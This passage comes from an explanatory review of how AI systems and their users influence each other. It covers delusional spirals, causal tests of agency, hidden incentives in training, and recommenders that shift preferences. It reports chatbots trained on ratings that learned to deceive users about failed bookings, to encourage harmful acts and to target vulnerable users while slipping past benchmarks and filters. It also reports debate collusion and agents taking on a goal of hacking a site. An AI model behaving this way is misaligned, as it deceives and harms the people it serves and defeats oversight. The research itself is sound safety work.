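Mehta and colleagues say they measured temporal dependence, not causation. An experiment that set out to deepen people's delusions would be unethical. They tested whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message after accounting for the user's own history, which can happen without any influence. For example, the labels for user messages agreed only moderately with human judgement. If the labels missed a user's growing conviction but the chatbot's messages reflected it, those messages would help predict the user's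 next one even if they had no effect on the user. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have affected how the model labelled the user's answer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, describes the conversations in more detail. It had the same number of participants, who came from a survey and a support group for people harmed by chatbots. A language model searched the messages for 28 kinds of content, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. These findings are consistent with the simulation,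 in which the chatbot reinforces whatever the user brings up. But everyone in the sample had reported harm, so neither study can show how often ordinary conversations develop this way.

### The case for leaving it out

Many effects are too weak to form a loop that matters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in medicine or product recommendation. Even where a loop exists, weak influence may die out. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a user's belief as the balance between two forces. One is the user's scepticism, which pulls them back towards uncertainty. The other is flattery, whose strength $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to it. If the user has no initial leaning, the log-odds $H$ of the false belief change according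 to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H,$$

where $r$ is the strength of the scepticism.

When $a$ is below $2r$, scepticism is strong enough that the user always returns to 50%. Above that threshold, there are two self-sustaining beliefs, one on each side of 50%. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $a = 1$. At $a = 1.2$, the user settles at about 74% confidence in one view or the other, and at $a = 2$, at about 90%. A one-way model would therefore give the right long-run answer only for users below the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues didn't estimate these strengths from data, so nobody knows how many real users are on each side of the threshold.

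The threshold also means that an average can be misleading. Flattery might be harmless for most users but still trap the few most susceptible to it, and a small share of a very large user base can be a lot of people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* therefore proposes that developers consider both how strongly a model's predictions affect the world and how serious the consequences would be.

Slow change is another reason to use a one-way model. On Chatbot Arena, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by only about 0.4 percentage points a week. A developer can therefore treat the voters' standards as fixed when comparing two models over one week, but not when comparing this year's ratings with last year's.

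The case for a one-way model is strongest when data are scarce. If the developer in the coin example estimates $e$ from two rounds with 1,000 people each, the standard error is about 0.22, which is larger than the true value of 0.2. An estimate of 0.38 would not be unusual, and it would lead the developer to choose $t = 0.42$ as the optimum. The actual risk would then be 0.271, which is higher than the risk from ignoring the shift (0.236) or always predicting 50% (0.25). With 100,000 people in each round, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, and modelling the shift would be much safer.

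In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study a related problem, in which a developer trains a model on a sample of people who react to its predictions and then deploys it to everyone. For example, a company might test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the app predicts while drivers elsewhere do the opposite, so the test makes the app look much better than it is.

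Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. The limits loosen as more people in the sample react and as the developer retrains on the same people, so they are tightest for the first model, trained before anyone reacted. They illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of these people (3%), and they treat these changes as reactions to a model's predictions. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30, on a scale where guessing 50% for everyone scores 0.69. The reactions accounted for 0.29 of this limit and ordinary sampling error for 0.01.

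A tighter guarantee doesn't mean the first model will predict best. In the coin example, retraining reduces the risk, but there the developer gets new data from the whole population in every round. A developer with only a small test group may do better to keep the first model and use the group to estimate how many people will react when everyone has access to it.

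## How do learned systems differ from simple causal actors?

A model without the return influence assumes that a system would behave the same way even if its effects were different. This is true of some things, such as the rock in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a specially made plug would, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. The rock is a simple causal actor because its effects don't explain its behaviour. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that customers reacted differently.

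Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name functional agency, because it concerns how a system works rather than what, if anything, it experiences.

### The mouse and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by arriving as planned or by a lucky slip:

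$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, going right succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$, and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that finds out about the change starts going left, while a rock that was sliding right keeps doing so. An observer who recorded only their directions before the change could not have told the mouse from the rock.

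An ordinary causal graph of this example has an arrow from the mouse's choice $D$ to its position $X$, and another from $X$ to whether it gets the cheese, $U$. The graph doesn't show why the mouse goes right. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the three, representing how its value is determined. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, and $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be.

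A graph with both kinds of variable is a mechanised causal graph. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because the mouse would change its decision rule if the ice or the cheese changed. The rock's graph has no arrows like these, which run from the consequences of a choice back to the rule behind it.

The test works only if the system can find out about the change. Moving the mouse to the left-hand square once doesn't change its decision rule, but the mouse can learn from experience if someone moves the cheese in every trial. A person can adapt sooner because the experimenter can tell them.

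### Finding the agents by experiment

Someone who draws a causal influence diagram normally decides in advance which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies them from experiments. The first step is to find the arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter varies one, holds every variable outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the second changes.

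The algorithm then looks for terminal arrows, which show that a system responds to something for its own sake. An arrow from one mechanism to another is terminal if it passes two checks:

- The response continues when the variable that the system responds to no longer affects anything else.
- The response stops when the system's own choice no longer affects anything.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule passes both checks. The cheese has no further effects in this graph, and a mouse whose choices made no difference would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. The arrow from the ice fails the first check, because the mouse could ignore how slippery the ice was if its position didn't affect its chance of getting cheese.

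A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. The algorithm therefore identifies the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as its utility, and the mouse's position as only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond to each intervention with the best available policy and not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to replace any variable's mechanism with any rule. Only decisions may have terminal arrows entering their mechanisms. Each agent's decisions must be linked to its own utilities and separate from other agents'.

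This last assumption fails in an assistance game, where a person and a robot share a reward, and the algorithm wrongly treats the two as a single agent. The experiments are easier to run in a simulation but impractical with people, since nobody can replace the way a person forms opinions with an arbitrary rule. For a real assistant and its users, they are mainly thought experiments in which the modeller has to state what would respond to what.

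### Frozen policies and the training behind them

A thermostat reacts to the temperature but fails the adaptation test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the new wiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but forms one together with the process that created it.

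The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. After training, a policy is usually frozen, so it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The frozen policy alone therefore fails the test, but the policy combined with its training process passes.

Suppose the news assistant's users, who used to reward confident summaries, begin to reward hedged ones. If the assistant has no access to its ratings, it keeps writing confident summaries until the developer next retrains it. A model that treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed is accurate until then, but its forecast for a year would be wrong.

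Current AI models can also adapt without retraining, because the conversation is part of their input. If a user explains that a lawyer will reject any unhedged summary, a capable assistant can start hedging at once. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, but it has responded to information about the effects of its summaries, so it passes the test within that conversation. If it also saves a note about the lawyer, the adaptation carries over to later conversations.

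Adapting in this way requires more than reacting to the user. If a program apologises whenever someone complains, and would keep doing so after learning that apologies make things worse, it is like the thermostat. An experimenter can test an assistant by telling it that its usual approach now has the opposite effect and checking whether it changes its behaviour in a way that serves its task. This tests only for effects that the assistant learns about, so an assistant might adapt to the lawyer and still fail to adapt to a gradual change in the user's taste that neither it nor the user has noticed.

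A deployed system's goals can also come from its context. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. A modeller who looked only at how training had shaped each agent would have missed where the goal came from.

Whether such a model's policy is fixed or adaptive therefore depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as a rule that maps an entire conversation to a reply, it never changes, but the rule for writing today's summary changes when the user mentions the lawyer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) argues that this is true in general, because an observer must first decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and concludes that any measurement of agency is relative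 to such choices.

Kenton and colleagues accept a similar point about the choice of variables. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that the thermometer will give correct readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision instead. The test is still useful, but the modeller has to specify a boundary and a period of time when asking whether an assistant is an agent. For one conversation, the modeller can draw the boundary around the assistant and its memory, but for a year of monthly updates, the boundary should include the developer's training process.

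### A recommender that looks safe

Mechanism variables can show an incentive that an ordinary influence diagram does not. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, to stop it from gaining clicks by making its users more extreme.

Their diagram contains the user's original opinion $H_1$, the system's model of the user $M$, the recommended content $D$ (the decision), the user's later opinion $H_2$ and the predicted clicks $U$ (the utility). An arrow runs from $D$ to $H_2$, but none runs from $H_2$ to $U$, so no path from $D$ to $U$ passes through $H_2$. By the path criterion, the recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinion. They judged the design safe on this basis.

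Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on where the user model came from. In the earlier recommender example, extreme posts got 0.82 clicks each and neutral posts 0.54, because extreme posts made most readers extreme and extreme readers clicked more. If the developer fits the user model to a record of those clicks, the model predicts more clicks for extreme posts, so the recommender shows them.

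Now suppose that people had reacted differently, and extreme posts had made only 5% of readers extreme. Those posts would have got

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.52$$

clicks each. The fitted model would have predicted more clicks for neutral posts, and the recommender would have shown those instead. Its policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, even though its reward never includes the current user's later opinion.

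In the mechanised graph, this dependence appears as the path

$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

The first arrow, the one the plain diagram can't show, runs from how people's opinions respond to recommendations to how the system calculates predicted clicks. It exists because past responses shaped the data. The second arrow shows the policy adapting to that calculation.

The path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues removes the first arrow, because its scores don't depend on how people really respond to extreme posts. But the plain diagram is the same for this design and the unsafe one. Freezing the user model is also not enough if the developer fitted it to data that already included the effect on opinions.

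Kenton and colleagues conclude that modellers can trust this kind of analysis only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of variables that aren't decisions. Human oversight can easily break this condition because an assistant's policy can change how people rate it. A modeller can draw that influence as an arrow in a mechanised graph, but can't use the existing path criterion to determine the resulting incentives.

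Kenton and colleagues read the path from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde D$ as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. The path doesn't show the direction of that influence, because a recommender penalised for changing opinions would also adapt to how people respond, but in order to change their opinions less. To find the direction, the modeller has to check which posts the recommender chooses when people become easier to influence.

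### When the diagram has the wrong agents

Failing to identify an agent can also hide an incentive. In the actor-critic method described earlier, an actor follows the scores of a critic that learns to predict reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram of this method leads to the wrong answer.

That diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Its scores affect this utility directly, without passing through the state of the world or the reward. By the single-agent criterion, the critic therefore has no incentive to influence either, although the whole system learns to seek reward.

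Suppose the actor has two actions, which lead to a good state with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, and otherwise to a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad state does so with probability 0.1. An accurate critic scores the actions at 0.26 and 0.74, so the actor chooses the second. If the actions swap effects and the critic relearns its scores, the actor switches to the first. But if someone freezes the critic's scores before the swap, the actor keeps choosing the second action, which now gives an average reward of 0.26.

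In the mechanised graph, one arrow therefore runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's scoring rule and another from that rule to the actor's policy, but none runs directly from the state to the actor. The algorithm correctly finds two agents, so an analysis designed for one agent doesn't apply. Kenton and colleagues also suggest a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. It has one agent, which does have an incentive to influence the state.

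They didn't prove that this simplification was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves it for a one-step version. It shows that the coarse diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that both predict the same behaviour under every intervention they share. The actor and critic together therefore act as a single agent that maximises reward, though neither has reward as its own utility.

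### Other ways of recognising an agent

An older alternative to the adaptation test is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires if this helps to explain and predict what it does. Levine argues that the stance is of little use for calculators but increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, if an agent books the wrong flight, its operator might ask what it was trying to do.

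This approach requires no experiments, but it needs some limit on which goals count. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly note that any behaviour maximises a constant utility. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also responds to changes elsewhere.

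Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a formal test in 2018. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, a system is an agent if an objective describes its behaviour much more briefly than a list of its actions would. A chess program makes many different moves, and "it tries to win" accounts for most of them. But if a system makes only one choice between left and right, the list is already too short for an objective to shorten it much. The test is also based only on a system's actual behaviour, so it can wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

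Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. A room with a working thermostat qualifies because it returns to roughly the same temperature from many starting points. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Someone modelling an assistant and its users often needs to make that distinction.

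The adaptation test handles the rock and the mouse better than these rivals, but it needs much more evidence. An analyst with only chat logs can't rerun a conversation with different user responses. In that case, treating the assistant as if it had a goal may be the most practical way to predict it, as long as the analyst doesn't take a good fit as proof that the assistant would adapt.

### What a capable system has to contain

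A system can adapt to a change in its effects without retraining only if it has some information about how its environment works. Several theorems show how much information it needs.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study systems that are given information about what has changed in their environment and must choose well without retraining. They compare such a system to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with several side effects. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. They prove that, in almost all environments, a system that chooses well after a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if the system always chooses optimally.

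This theorem covers only tasks in which the system's decision doesn't influence the environment that determines its utility, such as classifying an image. It therefore excludes tasks with feedback effects on that environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks, but they haven't proved it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover systems that change their environment. They consider a system that can pursue many different goals, each of which may require up to $n$ steps in order. The system succeeds at each goal at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. They prove that anyone who can query its policy can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

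$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts this knowledge by offering the system choices between goals. Suppose the mouse will make 100 attempts to go right and must first bet on whether more than $k$ of them will succeed. A mouse that knows how slippery the ice is will bet on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 60 and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. It switches when $k$ is about 75, which reveals that it slips about a quarter of the time.

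For a probability of 0.75 and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is 0.20 if the system can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.065 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. A system that is good at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model of its environment, but that model may still be poor for rare events. For a probability of 0.01, the maximum error at 101 steps is 0.015, larger than the probability itself.

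Richens, Abel and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem has a proven exception for systems that optimise only the immediate result of an action. Even an optimal policy for such a system may reveal nothing about the probabilities. This fits the idea that a system with a short optimisation horizon has less reason to learn how its actions change people, although the theorem doesn't show what a particular training method will produce.

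The 2025 theorem assumes that the system sees the whole state of the environment and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. A system that randomises its actions must still learn its environment, though the model extracted from it is less accurate. The extension brings the theory closer to the case of human overseers, whose opinions no system can observe directly.

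The theorems don't show that every good assistant contains an accurate model of how it changes its users. They assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome probabilities. A user whose standards rise breaks this assumption unless the modeller includes those standards in the state. The assistant would also have to succeed at goals that depend on how the user changes. The theorems also don't show that a system uses its model to plan; Richens, Abel and colleagues say only that the policy contains the information. A frozen policy may therefore contain an accurate model of last year's users and still fail to adapt to this year's.

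### Groups that act as one agent

If an actor and a critic can form one agent, larger groups may too. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if modelling it as a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts how it responds to interventions.

One study simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country voted on how much pollution to allow, and each citizen weighed the benefits of pollution against its costs. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, then tried to predict pollution with a simpler model that treated each country as one agent with its own utility. They compared the simpler model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

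| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that reward honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The good result for the method with payments was expected, because the citizens' combined utility has exactly the form that the simpler model assumes. The median vote is a better test, since nothing guaranteed that it would make a country act like an agent. With a random dictator, treating countries as agents did worse than the baseline. Part of that error comes from the random draw, which no model could predict.

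Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' ways of behaving never respond to changes elsewhere, given certain conditions on how the detailed model maps onto the simpler one. A collection of rocks, for example, can't be an agent in this sense, however complicated its effects.

Language models that adapt to one another's messages don't meet this condition, even if their weights are frozen. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that developers could use their framework to look for collusion in debate, where two systems argue before a human judge. If the two adapted to each other so that they jointly pursued their own goal, the judge would face one agent instead of two opponents. Jørgensen and colleagues have so far applied the framework only to the actor-critic example and simulated voters, not to language models.

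## When does training teach a system to exploit its influence on people?

What a system learns depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so training can reward a system for changing people without teaching it to do so. In the earlier example of local-news and politics readers, political stories bring more approvals over thirty days. But if training scores each story only by that day's rating, the assistant learns to show local news.

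*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender causes such a shift if it changes its users' interests or drives some users away. These shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. They are a problem when a system that should get better at predicting people makes people easier to predict instead.

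In their terms, an incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Otherwise it is revealed. A developer who mistakes a hidden incentive for an absent one may reveal it by changing the training method.

### How an outer loop reveals an incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. Always cooperating averages 0 points a step, and always defecting averages −0.5. The developer wants a short-sighted learner, so it should defect.

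Learners trained only on their immediate reward almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward and the inner learning rule had not changed.

A learner that cooperates with probability $p$ earns on average

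$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

points a step. The inner algorithm registers only the half-point cost of cooperating. The outer loop compares whole learners, and the more cooperative ones score higher because they benefit from their own earlier choices. A developer who tries out several assistants for a month and keeps the one with the best final ratings is running a similar outer loop, even if each assistant trained only on single ratings.

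The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that cooperates loses half a point and another learner gets the benefit. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, though it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and a replacement round after every step.

Swapping worked poorly as a remedy in a simulated news recommender, where showing people a topic made them more interested in it. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The remedy may have failed because these recommenders change users just by showing them what they like, which swapping does not prevent.

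### Predicting the shift before deployment

A developer can predict how a recommender would change people and penalise it for those changes, instead of hiding the incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and their engagement with an item $x$ as $u_t^\top x$. The developer can't observe $u_t$, only the items the recommender offered and the one the user chose.

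A neural network learns to estimate a user's current preferences from this history. An assumed rule turns the estimate into a probability for each choice, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. To assess a new recommender, the developer has it repeatedly offer items to a simulated user, adding each simulated choice to the history.

The developer also needs a way to judge the predicted shift. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good preferences and instead use two reference points: the user's initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would have developed under random recommendations. Their penalised objective gives equal weight to engagement under all three sets of preferences:

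$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t\right].$$

They tested this on simulated users whose choices were less random, and so easier to satisfy, in one region of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
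| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards that region. Its items were worth nothing to users by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%.

These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender on the learned user model, its true total was 3.36, but the learned model estimated it at 7.17. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it was useful for comparing designs. However, a developer who approved any recommender whose estimated score exceeded a fixed threshold could have approved the harmful one.

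Carroll and colleagues built the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase the system's reward, so the results can't show how often manipulating real people would do the same. A random feed is also only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender.

### Training chatbots on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiments on language models, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots in four settings on ratings from simulated users, using about 128,000 different opening situations.

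| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking help | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
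| Political questions | A user's question reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and the next round used the updated chatbot.

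Before training, the chatbot was almost entirely harmless, except for some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour increased sharply within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

The settings reward different kinds of influence. In therapy talk and political questions, users already have the desire or opinion, so the chatbot can gain by matching it. In booking help, it gains by giving users a false belief or steering them away from booking. In the advice setting, it also gains by changing what people do, because users who take the harmful action have a good experience and give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which would change users' preferences more deeply. The experiments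 therefore show a chatbot learning to exploit raters' weaknesses, but not to change their standards.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-talk experiment so that most users were independent-minded and their ratings favoured good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while treating the others properly. It could recognise the vulnerable users from background notes that described them as, for example, easily persuaded, but the result also held when the notes didn't call them gullible.

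Selecting only the best-rated conversations as positive examples may help explain why so few vulnerable users are enough to teach a system to exploit its influence. Suppose 3 of 160 conversations in a round are with vulnerable users, and all three contain harmful replies and are among the ten selected. Vulnerable users then make up about 2% of the conversations but 30% of the positive examples.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark often barely moved, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. When 2% of the users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. The benchmark prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

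Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations.** GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation, and training left out those it found harmful. This often helped, but in booking help the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

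In therapy talk and political questions, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. Blocking the worst examples is therefore not enough if the more harmful of two replies that pass the filter still gets the higher rating.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded any written reasoning. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot aimed to manipulate anyone.

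### Newer experiments and the limits of simulated users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were vulnerable, and the study measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

Exploitation appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84) but more in advice on actions (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Controlled changes to the settings showed that the reversal depended on features such as whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist. In therapy talk, larger models also found harmless ways to earn high ratings, even from vulnerable users.

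The learning algorithm also mattered. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, a method that can reinforce only what a model already says fairly often. A model that almost never gives harmful advice has little chance to learn that such advice is rewarded. Eshuijs and colleagues found this protection disappeared when training used replies the model hadn't generated itself.

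Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would become harmful, but a sycophancy benchmark predicted exploitation well in the advice setting, where a model has to infer what the user wants to hear.

All of these users were simulated, and some situations were artificial. The booking tool always failed, for instance, and harmful actions reliably led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since only a few real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. This is a good argument that exploitation is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is.

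*PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users. The human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply onwards. The size and direction of the influence between user and model also differed between human and simulated conversations, so simulated conversations may become less realistic as they go on. An experiment that relies on simulated users could therefore misjudge this mutual influence even if each rating looks plausible.

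### Ratings from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

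| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so repeatedly for no reason. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%. The experiment shows that training on real reactions can teach a model to exploit their quirks. It doesn't show the targeted harm that Williams and colleagues found, but Han and colleagues weren't looking for it.

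Training can also teach a system to exploit errors in a model of people instead of influencing people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot. A reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In a live test, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less. The developers now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

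The flattering GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, shows how such a fault can pass a developer's checks. OpenAI reported that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive response.

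User feedback had thus helped OpenAI both to train the model and to approve it. A test based on users' approval is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. Its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, which would require training the same update without them.

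OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people later regret, but optimising over a longer period can also reward a system for changing what satisfies them. Long-term signals are also hard to learn from. In simulated dialogues, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that predicted long-term retention differed little between possible replies. An incentive to keep users coming back may therefore have little effect on training.

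### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A developer can shorten the horizon without giving up on long-term usefulness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Their method credits action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only with

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t),$$

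where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

They tested the method in three settings where a system could prepare a trick in one step and profit from it later:

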